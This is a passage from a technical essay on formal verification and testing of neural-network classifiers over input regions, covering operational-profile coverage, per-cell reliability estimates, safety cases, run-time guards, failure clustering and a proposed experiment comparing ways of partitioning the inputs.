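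Drawing regions on features from a separate model is less circular. Sentence-BERT was not trained on the R-U-A-Robot labels, so a box of its embeddings can contain both classes, and the classifier can fail the check. But the classifier receives only the embedding. If two sentences with different true labels have the same embedding, every region that contains one also contains the other, and the classifier must give them the same answer.

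## How do results for regions support a safety claim about the whole classifier?

A safety claim, such as that the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in 1,000, is about all the inputs the classifier will receive in use, but each proof covers only one region. To support the claim with these proofs, we need to know how often real inputs fall in the proved regions and how often the classifier is wrong on inputs outside them.

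The share of inputs that the proofs cover depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. A road-sign classifier has one profile in a city and another on a motorway. Moving the car between them doesn't change how the classifier labels any given input, so the proofs stay valid, but they may cover a much smaller share of the inputs it receives.

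### Four bins

A plain account of coverage would put every operational input in one of four bins.

| Bin | Inputs it contains |
|---|---|
| Proved | those in a region where the verifier ruled out every wrong label |
| Refuted | those in a region with a counterexample, and in no proved region |
| Undecided | those only in regions where the verifier timed out, finished some of the labels or never ran |
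| Outside | those in no region |

The last bin contains the sparse clusters that DeepSafe discards and the gaps between balls. It also contains nearly everything close to a single-point cluster, whose region is just that point. An input in the refuted bin isn't necessarily misclassified, since one counterexample refutes a region even if the classifier is nearly always right there.

We can estimate the four shares without labels by recording inputs from real use and counting how many fall in each bin. With 2,000 independent recordings, a share of 9% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The recordings should be new, because the regions were drawn around the old data and will contain too much of it.

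Suppose a team has 1,000 regions that don't overlap, with these results:

| Bin | Regions | Average share of use per region | Total share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 900 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Refuted | 40 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Undecided | 60 | 0.6% | 36% |
| Outside | none | | 35% |

The team could truthfully report proofs for 90% of its regions, even though those proofs cover only 9% of the inputs. Such a mismatch is easy to produce because small regions are the easiest to verify and usually receive the fewest inputs.

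DeepSafe fully proved 18 ACAS Xu clusters. If each proved L1 ball contains about eight data points, as estimated earlier for an average cluster, the 18 together contain about 144 of the 2.7 million points, or 0.005%. The densest clusters are probably larger than average, but even ten times as many points would be less than 0.1% of the data.

### What the proofs add to ordinary testing

Let P be the share of use in the proved bin. Suppose testers draw n random operational inputs from the other three bins and the classifier labels all of them correctly. By the earlier rule for fresh samples, its error rate in those bins is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the whole classifier,

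error rate ≤ (1 − P) · 3/n + P · q

where q is an upper limit on the impurity of the proved regions taken together. (If q is also a 95% limit, the sum holds with at least 90% confidence.)

With no proofs, 3,000 tests give a limit of 0.1%. If we could take q to be zero, the same tests would give 0.091% when P is 9% and 0.01% when P is 90%. So the proofs lower the limit substantially only when they cover most of the use.

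For the average error rate of one fixed classifier, the proofs add nothing unless we have a reason besides labelled samples to trust the regions' labels, such as an expert's rule. If we only know q from m labelled samples that all agreed with their regions' labels, q is about 3/m. But if we had run the classifier on those same samples and it had got them all right, we would have the same limit of 3/m on its error rate without using a verifier.

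Proofs are more useful when the classifier keeps changing. Impurity is a property of the region, so if the regions stay fixed, one limit on q applies to every classifier that passes there, however many the developers try. A test set, by contrast, becomes less useful as developers keep choosing the network that does best on it. Proofs also cover unlikely inputs that random tests would miss and an attacker might look for.

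### Adding up small cells

The four bins treat a region with one rare mistake in the same way as a region where the classifier is usually wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, instead estimate an error rate for every region. Their regions are small cells that together fill the input space, and the overall probability of misclassifying the next input is

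λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input lands in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. For example, if three cells receive 70%, 20% and 10% of inputs and have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, then the overall error rate λ is 0.07% + 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.77%. The plain average of the three error rates is 2.03%, which is too high because the cell with the highest error rate receives the fewest inputs.

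Their main example has two features, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest L-infinity distance between two data points with different labels and make the cells slightly narrower than that. The distance was 0.004013, so they used cells 0.004 wide, which gives a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's probability of use from the data.
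3. Decide on one true label for each cell.
4. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier gives a different label.
5. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use, and add the results.

A grid is a third way to form regions, besides K-Means and the label-aware methods. The placement of its cells doesn't depend on where the data points lie, and the cells get their labels afterwards. Labels affect the shapes of the regions only through the cell width.

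With that cell width, no cell can contain data points with different labels, but the true label could still change between the points. On another artificial data set with denser points, the smallest distance between points with different labels was 0.002001, so the grid needed 500 × 500 cells. More data can shrink this distance but never increase it, so the measured distance may overstate the real gap (r-separation) between the classes.

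For step 2, Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a smooth hill and averages the hills to get a probability density. They multiply the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, so a density of 2 would mean that 0.0032% of use falls in that cell. The hills' width setting was 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimate would blur any narrow peak in use.

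This step needs data that follow the operational profile, but the data don't need labels. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often balance their training data between classes. A road sign that drivers see once a year could then appear as common as a speed limit sign.

Step 4 assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. A verifier can replace the sampling where it succeeds, because a fully proved cell has an error rate of zero if its label is right. If a proof covers 80% of a cell, the error rate is at most 20%. (Zhao and colleagues suggest setting λᵢ to the proved share itself, but they must mean one minus that share.)

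### Cells with no data

In step 3, each cell gets the label of the data points in it. If later data show that a cell contains points with different labels, Zhao and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the classifier is always wrong there. For an empty cell, they run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and take its most common prediction as the true label.

This checks the classifier against its own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote picks the wrong label and the estimated error rate is zero. With two labels, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%, whatever the real rate is.

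Zhao and colleagues defend the vote by assuming that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. With two labels, this assumption is enough for the vote to give the true label, given enough samples. It isn't enough with ten labels, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. A classifier that gives the true label for 20% of a cell and the same wrong label for the other 80% is more accurate than guessing, but the vote still gives the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if the classifier does very badly in some part of the space, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

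An easy precaution is to calculate λ twice, the second time assuming that the classifier is always wrong in empty cells. If the two results are far apart, the estimate depends mainly on the vote.

The vote may already have affected the published results, which for the three artificial data sets were as follows.

| Data set | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
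| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, λ is higher than the plain average because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the class boundary, where inputs are also most common. But λ is also much lower than the test error, which is harder to explain because the two estimate the same probability if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes.

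Zhao and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that the classifiers are robust. The vote seems at least as likely a cause, since it hides exactly the mistakes that fill a whole empty cell. The gap is about tenfold for the sparse data and small for the dense data, which fits this explanation. The test sets could also be too small or unrepresentative, so the cause isn't certain.

The upper limits on λ also look too low. Zhao and colleagues calculate the 97.5% limit as the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. For the main example, they list a variance of 0.000004, whose square root is 0.002, so the limit should be about 0.88%. They list 0.4899%, which matches what we get by leaving out the square root. Either they made this mistake, or the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

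The variance also relies on treating every Opᵢ and λᵢ as independent of the others, which they concede is hard to justify.

### Cells for images

A grid over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would need far too many cells, so Zhao and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They divide the compressed space into cells, using eight numbers for an MNIST image and 16 for a CIFAR-10 image, but measure error rates in pixel space, in small balls around actual images.

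Even this leaves too many cells, so they check only the cells with the highest estimated use.

| Data set | Cells checked | Time per cell | Total time | Test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.43 seconds | about 20 hours | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 6.74 seconds | about 43 hours | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The estimates here are higher than the test errors because small changes to the pixels easily cause these networks to misclassify images, and the method counts such changes as part of normal use. A real camera may not produce them at that rate.

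The unchecked cells also need an error rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the classifier is always wrong in the others. This is safe, but it adds one percentage point to λ, so it can't support a claim of one error in 1,000. They also mention giving the unchecked cells the average error rate of the checked ones. That could be far too optimistic, since the classifier probably had less data to learn from in the unchecked cells.

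In their extension of the method, Dong and colleagues take a random sample of balls around rebuilt data points and weight each ball's error rate by its estimated probability of use. This seems to count the operational profile twice if the data already follow it. Suppose 80% of inputs are of an easy kind that the classifier always gets right, and 20% are of a hard kind with a 10% error rate. The true overall error rate, λ, is 2%. A random sample of 100 balls would have about 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones. If each easy ball also gets four times the weight of a hard one, the estimate falls to about 0.6%. An unweighted average would be right for data that follow the profile, while the weights are useful when the data are spread evenly over the space.

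Zhao and colleagues list five unsolved problems: estimating the operational profile of high-dimensional inputs, determining the true labels of cells, describing how inputs vary within a small region, finding rare mistakes efficiently, and choosing which regions to sample.

### From an error rate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dong and colleagues show where λ fits in one. Engineers first identify the hazards, then draw a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause each hazard. They then work back from the tolerable probability of the hazard to a limit for each component.

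For example, suppose an underwater vehicle hits an obstacle only if its image classifier misses the obstacle and its sonar also fails. If the tolerable probability of a collision is one in 100,000 per obstacle and the sonar fails once in 100, the classifier can miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the same conditions often cause both to fail, the limit has to be much stricter.

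The tolerable probability comes from regulation. Dong and colleagues mention the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They expect many targets for learning systems to be based on average human performance.

The fault tree also shows which mistakes are dangerous, so an engineer may want a separate λ for each kind of mistake. Proofs of targeted robustness are well suited to this analysis.

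An error rate per input can also be misleading. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a λ of 0.49% means about 176 misclassified pictures an hour. The model assumes that successive inputs are independent, but consecutive pictures are alike, so the errors may come in runs. Misclassifying one obstacle in 20 consecutive pictures is far more dangerous than making 20 single mistakes spread over an hour. The fault tree therefore needs an error rate per obstacle, which λ doesn't provide.

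### Predicting how fast a driver takes over

The Safe-SCAD project applied region proofs to cars that drive themselves most of the time but sometimes need the driver to take over. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, the team built a neural network that predicts a driver's takeover behaviour, including reaction time, from sensor measurements of the driver's body and the car. A conventional software controller uses these predictions to decide when to issue alerts.

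The team formed clusters with label-guided K-Means, as DeepSafe does, but set the radii differently. For each centroid, it searched for the largest ball that the verifier Marabou could verify. Such a search can halve the range of possible radii at each step, because a proof for one ball also covers every smaller ball with the same centre. If radius 1 fails and 0.5 passes, the next attempt is 0.75. Ten attempts narrow the range to about a thousandth of its starting size. A timeout has to count as a failure, so a slow verifier gives smaller balls.

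Searching for the largest provable ball makes good use of the verifier, but the radius then depends on the classifier's outputs, whereas DeepSafe's depends on the data. In the toy example from the first section, the A points lie at 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so their centroid is at about 0.23. DeepSafe uses the points' average distance from the centroid as the radius, which gives a ball from about 0.08 to 0.39. The largest provable ball extends up to about 0.69, where the classifier switches to B, so it includes the inputs from 0.6 to 0.69, which the classifier gets wrong. The search always grows the region until the classifier's answer changes, even if the true label changes earlier.

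One remedy is to cap the radius using the data, for example at half the distance from the centroid to the nearest point of another class. In the toy example, that point is the B at 0.7, so the ball would stop at about 0.47, before the true switch.

Another problem is that two drivers with the same sensor readings may react at different speeds, as may one driver on different days. The readings may then have no single true label, however small the region. A proof can still show that the network predicts "fast" throughout a region, but the safety claim depends on the probability that a driver with readings in that region actually reacts fast, which can only be estimated from driver data.

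### Proved regions as run-time guards

The University of York suggests using proved regions as run-time guards. A safety controller could also search them to judge how far to trust a prediction.

A guard stores the centre, radius and label of each proved ball. For each new input, it computes the distance to every centre and accepts the network's answer if the input lies in one of the balls. Otherwise it triggers a fallback. In the driving example, the controller could assume a slow driver and warn earlier. This check takes little computation when there are few features. With 7,000 balls and five features, the guard compares 35,000 pairs of numbers per input, far fewer than a small processor can handle in a second.

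Inside a proved ball, the proof establishes the network's answer in advance, so the guard could return the stored label without running the network. Running it is still a useful check on the equipment, because an answer that differs from the stored label means something has gone wrong, perhaps a memory fault, a rounding error or the wrong version of the network.

The activation monitors described earlier accept inputs that resemble the training data, whereas this guard accepts inputs for which a proof exists, and neither can detect a false proof.

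A guard is practical only if its coverage is high enough. With the 1,000 regions from the earlier example, the guard would accept 9% of inputs and send 91% to the fallback. If the fallback in a car were an early warning, the driver would get one nearly every time, be annoyed, and might start to ignore the warnings.

The University of York also asks how to combine proofs about a network with the verification of the conventional software around it. One way is to use new labelled data to measure the network's error rate separately inside and outside the guard's regions. Suppose 60% of inputs fall inside, with an error rate of 1%, and 40% fall outside, with an error rate of 10%. The network's overall error rate is then 4.6%. If the fallback is always safe, only the errors inside the regions remain dangerous, which is 0.6% of all inputs. Engineers can put that figure in a model of the controller,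 along with the drawbacks of using the fallback for 40% of inputs.

### What an assessor would still ask

In its guidance, the University of York says verification should provide auditable evidence that a model will meet its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. Region proofs provide some of this evidence because they cover all the unseen inputs in a region. The university also calls for test data that are separate from the training data and cover enough cases. It notes that, for verification methods in general, assumptions about the environment need to be checked separately.

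For a set of proved regions, an assessor could reasonably ask:

- Who decided that each region's label is right for its unseen inputs, and did they use anything besides the data that formed the region?
- Where did the estimate of the operational profile come from? Inputs recorded in summer from volunteers may not represent winter driving by the public.
- Do the proofs apply to the exact network in the product? Retraining changes the weights, so every region needs a new proof.
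- Has anyone tested the fallback as thoroughly as the network? With low coverage, it handles most of the inputs.
- What happens when the use of the system changes?

A guard can help with the last of these by recording the share of inputs that fall inside the proved regions. If that share drops from 60% to 40% after the product reaches a new country, the engineers know that the operational profile has changed before anyone has labelled the new inputs. A steady share is weaker evidence that the profile has stayed the same, since inputs could have shifted from one proved region to another or changed within the same one.

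## When is it better to leave the labels out?

A verifier needs one required label for each region, but a tester doesn't, because a person can give each test input its own true label. A region used for testing may therefore contain several classes. A tester cares more about whether the classifier's mistakes are concentrated in a few regions, and class labels may be a poor guide to that.

### Where failures are concentrated

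Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, describe the ideal region for testing as a revealing one, where either every input fails or none does, so a single test is enough. A label-pure region, where all inputs have the same true label, need not be revealing. For example, a classifier may read stop signs correctly by day and misread them at night.

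Few real regions are revealing, so the benefit of a partition depends on how densely the failures fill their region. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, the classifier mislabels 8 of them, and we can run only two tests. Two random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154. We could instead divide the inputs into two parts and test one random input from each. If all 8 failures lie in a part with s inputs, the probability of finding one is 8/s.

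| Size of the part with all 8 failures | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 inputs | 0.80 |
| 50 inputs | 0.16 |
| 99 inputs | 0.081 |

In the last row, one of the two tests goes to the only input in the other part, which the classifier gets right, so the partition does about half as well as random testing.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, show that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse, or the same. It is never worse if all parts are the same size and get the same number of tests. To see why, suppose k equal parts have failure rates θ₁ to θₖ and each gets one test. The probability that no test finds a failure is (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θₖ). For a fixed average failure rate θ, this product is largest when all the rates are equal. It then equals (1 − θ)ᵏ, the probability that k random tests find no failure.

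The gain from equal parts can be tiny, as in the row for 50 inputs, but it can be larger with more parts. Ten random tests find at least one of the 8 failures with probability 0.57. One test in each of ten equal parts does no better if the failures lie in eight different parts, but the probability rises to 0.80 if they all lie in the same part.

Labels help only if they separate the failures from the other inputs. Suppose the 100 inputs are photographs, 50 of class A and 50 of class B. Ten were taken in the dark, five from each class, and the classifier mislabels four dark As and four dark Bs. Splitting by label gives two parts with 4 failures each, so the chance of finding a failure is 0.154, the same as for random testing. Splitting by brightness raises it to 0.80, even though the dark part has a purity of only 0.5. K-Means might well find this split without labels, because dark photographs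 have similar pixel values. But if A were a rare class with ten inputs and the classifier mislabelled 8 of them, splitting by label would give 0.80 instead.

Leaving the labels out also lets us cluster inputs recorded in real use, which usually have no labels yet. People then need to label only the inputs chosen for testing.

### Clusters of failures

Clustering can also help explain failures that testing has already found. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) builds on HUDD and SAFE, two methods that the same team had developed for this purpose. Both group images that a network got wrong, without using class labels.

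HUDD computes heatmaps for each image, which record how much each neuron contributed to the network's output. It groups images with similar heatmaps by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. It does this separately for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. SAFE takes features from a separate network trained on ImageNet, without using the tested network's internals. It then reduces the number of features and applies DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense areas and treats isolated points as noise.

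An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster to work out what those images have in common. For a network that checks who is sitting in a car, one cluster might show child seats with a bag in them. The engineer still needs true labels to know which images the network got wrong, so these methods leave labels out only when grouping the images.

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 combinations of feature extraction, feature reduction and clustering algorithm. They used six networks for cars, which detect things such as gaze direction, drowsiness and head pose. Nobody knows for certain why a network fails on an ordinary image, so they altered images that the networks had handled correctly, for example by darkening or blurring them or drawing sunglasses on the driver. This gave 29 pairs of a network and a known cause of failure.

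They also use the word purity, but measure it by cause instead of class label. For each cluster, they find the share of images with the most common cause, then average these shares over the clusters. A cluster of two images therefore counts as much as a cluster of 76, whereas the purity measure used so far gives larger clusters more weight. They count a cause as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of some cluster. In the table, VGG-16 and Inception-V3 are networks trained on ImageNet, and UMAP is a method that reduces the features to two while keeping similar images close together.

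| Features | Clustering | Average purity by cause | Causes covered, of 29 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | K-Means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 |
| VGG-16 with UMAP | K-Means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 |
| VGG-16 with UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 |
| Inception-V3 with UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN. They attribute K-Means' weaker results to its preference for round clusters, but the number of clusters also differs, and 19 clusters can't cover 29 causes. A fair comparison would give both algorithms the same number of clusters.

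They estimate that the recommended method saves 91% of the work of looking at every altered image. This estimate assumes that looking at a cluster, shown as a short animation, takes no more work than looking at one image. Their earlier user study found that people could identify the cause from five images per cluster. Looking at five images from each of the 174 clusters would mean looking at up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, which would save at least 56% of the work.

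We don't know how much these clusters mix class labels. For the networks that classify images, each cause affected the same number of images from every class, so a single cluster of all the dark images for gaze detection would contain equal numbers of eight labels. But the recommended method made 77 clusters for head pose, close to the 72 possible combinations of eight causes and nine poses, so it may have separated the poses as well as the causes.

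One result suggests that using class labels can make clustering worse. Attaoui and colleagues retrained some of the feature networks on each tested network's own task before clustering. The median purity by cause was 80% without this retraining, but fell to 40% for DBSCAN and a related algorithm, and to 27% for K-Means, when it was added. They attribute the drop to the retrained networks losing features that didn't help with the task, such as those needed to recognise the alterations. The labels may not be the only reason, since the retraining images also included no altered ones.

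Rare causes were harder to find. In a second experiment, the recommended method covered every cause that accounted for more than about 18% of the failures, but only 85% of the rarer causes. With the same features, K-Means covered 87% of the more common causes and 46% of the rarer ones. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures, because DBSCAN tends to treat a very small group as noise and K-Means spreads it over other clusters.

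The recommended method also did well on unaltered images from three of the networks, with a purity of 87% and every listed cause covered. The causes for these images came from simulator settings, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. The 87% overstates how well the method separated the causes, because 279 of the drowsiness network's 283 failures had the same listed cause, so almost any cluster would be nearly pure. Even putting all of each network's failures in one cluster would give an average purity of about 55%.

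### What mixed clusters can reveal

The gaze data also show why mixed clusters deserve attention. Of 5,371 misclassified images, 4,766 (89%) had a gaze angle near a border between two directions. "Near" seems to mean within a quarter of a 45-degree sector, which would include half of all angles. If the test images were spread evenly over the angles, the network was about eight times as likely to fail near a border as elsewhere.

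Images on either side of the border between two classes can look almost the same, so unsupervised clustering will often group them together. Label-guided K-Means splits such a cluster, and DeepSafe's density filter may then discard the pieces. In the ten-point example, both single-point clusters came from mixed groups. DeepSafe's checks may therefore concentrate on the parts of each class where mistakes are least likely.

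A cluster may contain mixed labels because the true label changes inside it, some inputs are ambiguous, or some recorded labels are wrong. There may also be too few clusters, so that two well-separated classes share one. We can test for this last cause by splitting the cluster again without labels. If 20 inputs labeled A lie between 0 and 1 and 20 labeled B lie between 5 and 6, one split raises the purity from 0.5 to 1. If the As and Bs alternate between 0 and 1, purity stays near 0.5 until the clusters are very small, and a person should look at the inputs.

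Label-guided K-Means can provide this information with almost no extra work, because its first step is ordinary K-Means. The software only has to save each mixed cluster before splitting it.

### Grouping to save time

Sometimes the only purpose of grouping is to make verification faster. BaVerLy, the verifier that *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* presents, checks local robustness in many small balls. It groups similar balls and verifies each group together:

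1. Run the centre of every ball through the network and record which neurons are active.
2. Build a tree of clusters by repeatedly merging the two whose members differ in the fewest neurons, judged by their most different pair.
3. Take a small group from the tree, with at most four or eight balls in the main experiments.
4. Analyse each ball separately through the early layers, then analyse the whole group together through the remaining layers.
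5. If the joint analysis finds a possible counterexample, check the ball it came from separately and continue with the others.

Grouping centres with similar activity reduces the number of neurons that the joint analysis has to split into two cases. BaVerLy also learns during the run which group sizes let it prove the most balls per second.

In 20 runs, each with 100 images of one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. The speed-up ranged from 1.4 to 4.1, and in the best case the time fell from 24 hours to 6. Much of the benefit comes from joining the balls inside the network. A variant that drew one box around each group's pixels proved at most two balls robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 balls in the same set in 1.36 hours.

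A poor grouping makes BaVerLy slower but doesn't change its answers, because each ball still gets its own result. Even so, its groups don't mix labels, because it runs on one class at a time and excludes images the network misclassifies. The joint check requires the same label for the whole group, so a group with two labels would always fail. Since BaVerLy tracks which ball each possible counterexample came from, it could probably require a different label for each ball, but the paper doesn't include a test of this.

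*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes a method that saves work by replacing each K-Means cluster with its centroid and the cluster's share of the probability, then passing only the centroids through the network. This needs no labels, but a centroid can behave differently from the points it replaces. For example, the centroid of −1 and 1 is 0, and a ReLU returns 0 for it, but the ReLU's average output for the two points is 0.5. The method may give a rough picture of how data move through a network, but it can't prove anything about a whole cluster. The paper illustrates it only with small worked examples.

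### Regions found from the network itself

If an expert can state a requirement for a large region, as with the ACAS Xu rules, we may not need to cluster the data. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, describes ε-ProVe, which divides such a region using the network's outputs. ε-ProVe runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from the region. It marks the region safe if all of them meet the requirement and unsafe if none do. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half along one feature and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

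The earlier calculation for fresh labels also applies here, but nobody has to label the inputs because the requirement concerns only the network's output. With 3,500 inputs per piece, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of every safe piece meets the requirement, even with 10,000 pieces. This is weaker than a proof, since up to 0.5% of a safe piece may violate the requirement.

| Network | Features | Safe pieces | Share marked safe | Comparison | Time for ε-ProVe |
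|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1%, exact | 0.4 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6%, from random sampling | 60.6 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3%, from random sampling | 26.9 seconds |

The exact calculation for the small network took nearly four hours. Halving each of the 784 features in an MNIST image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so the method is much better suited to problems with few features.

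If the requirement is wrong, ε-ProVe can also mark regions as safe where the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose we required the toy classifier to output A everywhere from 0 to 1. ε-ProVe would mark 0 to 0.5 as safe, then 0.5 to 0.625, then 0.625 to 0.6875, getting closer to 0.6946, where the classifier's output switches. But the true label changes at 0.6, so some of the pieces marked safe contain mistakes.

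*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses balls instead of boxes. For a given centre, the method finds the nearest input that violates the requirement, and the distance to it is the largest safe radius. It then moves the centre and repeats. One version averages violations found in several directions, which moves the ball towards the middle of the safe area. Another starts new balls near the edges of earlier ones to cover more of that area.

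For a network with three features that predicts power flows in an electrical grid, the L-infinity ball had a radius of 16.24, compared with 4.52 from a simpler bound. On MNIST, most of the radii were below 0.07, similar to those in an ordinary local robustness check. The radius is safe only if the violation used to set it is the nearest one. The faster solver guarantees this only under certain conditions, so it would be sensible to check the finished ball with a verifier.

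The search for many balls starts from one data point and its label, so it needs far fewer labels than DeepSafe. But its balls, like the largest provable balls in Safe-SCAD, can grow into areas where the true label is different.

### The missing comparison

Gopinath and colleagues contrast ordinary and label-guided K-Means only in an illustrative figure, and all their experiments use label-guided clusters. Attaoui and colleagues compare many ways of clustering but don't give the clusters to a verifier. Casadio and colleagues verify boxes around K-Means clusters of sentences, but every cluster comes from a single class.

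None of the studies discussed here verifies the same classifier on both label-guided and ordinary clusters with equal numbers of regions, so we can't tell from them how much the labels improve verification in practice. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair experiment would compare several partitions using the same network, data, verifier and time limit. Label-guided K-Means would run first because it determines the number of regions, k, and the other partitions would then have the same number.

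| Partition | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Label-guided K-Means | the method in question |
| Ordinary K-Means | the same algorithm without labels |
| K-Means that repeatedly splits the widest cluster | repeated splitting without labels |
| K-Means within each class | labels without repeated splitting |
| Random data points as centres | no clustering |

Repeated splitting could be useful even without labels. Suppose label-guided K-Means led to correct proofs for 24% of new inputs, repeatedly splitting the widest cluster without labels for 23%, and ordinary K-Means for 15%. The labels would then have added only about one percentage point, though they would seem to have added nine if we compared only the two K-Means methods.

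The regions would also need to be comparable in size, because small ones are easier to verify. One way is to scale the radii in each partition until its regions contain the same share, say 30%, of new inputs that were not used to form the regions.

Researchers need to decide in advance how to handle mixed clusters. Requiring the majority label would make even a perfect classifier fail. Leaving these clusters unchecked would be fairer, as long as their inputs count as unproved. Researchers could also run a second analysis that allows any label present in the cluster, but they should report those weaker proofs separately.

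The main result would be the share of new inputs that lie in a proved region and whose true label matches that region's label. The number of proved regions would be a poor main result because dividing the inputs into many tiny regions could raise it. The researchers should also report false proofs, false alarms, real mistakes and total verification time. To measure false proofs, they need a problem where the true label of every input is known, such as an artificial data set. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table that the networks replace could supply reference labels.

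A second part of the experiment would compare the partitions for testing. The researchers could alter some inputs in known ways, as Attaoui and colleagues did, and test one input from each region. They would count the failures and the different causes found. The comparison should include k random tests, since an uneven partition can do worse than random testing.

All of this should be repeated with several trained networks and several K-Means starting points. Le and Cao found that networks differing only in their random seed can give quite different verification results, so results from a single network could favour one partition by chance.

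Label-guided K-Means needs a label for every data point, while ordinary K-Means forms its clusters without labels. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of regions doesn't account for this advantage of ordinary K-Means, so if labels are expensive, the researchers should also run the testing comparison with equal numbers of labels. With 60,000 labels in total, label-guided K-Means might use 59,000 to form the regions and leave 1,000 for testing, whereas ordinary K-Means could use all 60,000 for testing.
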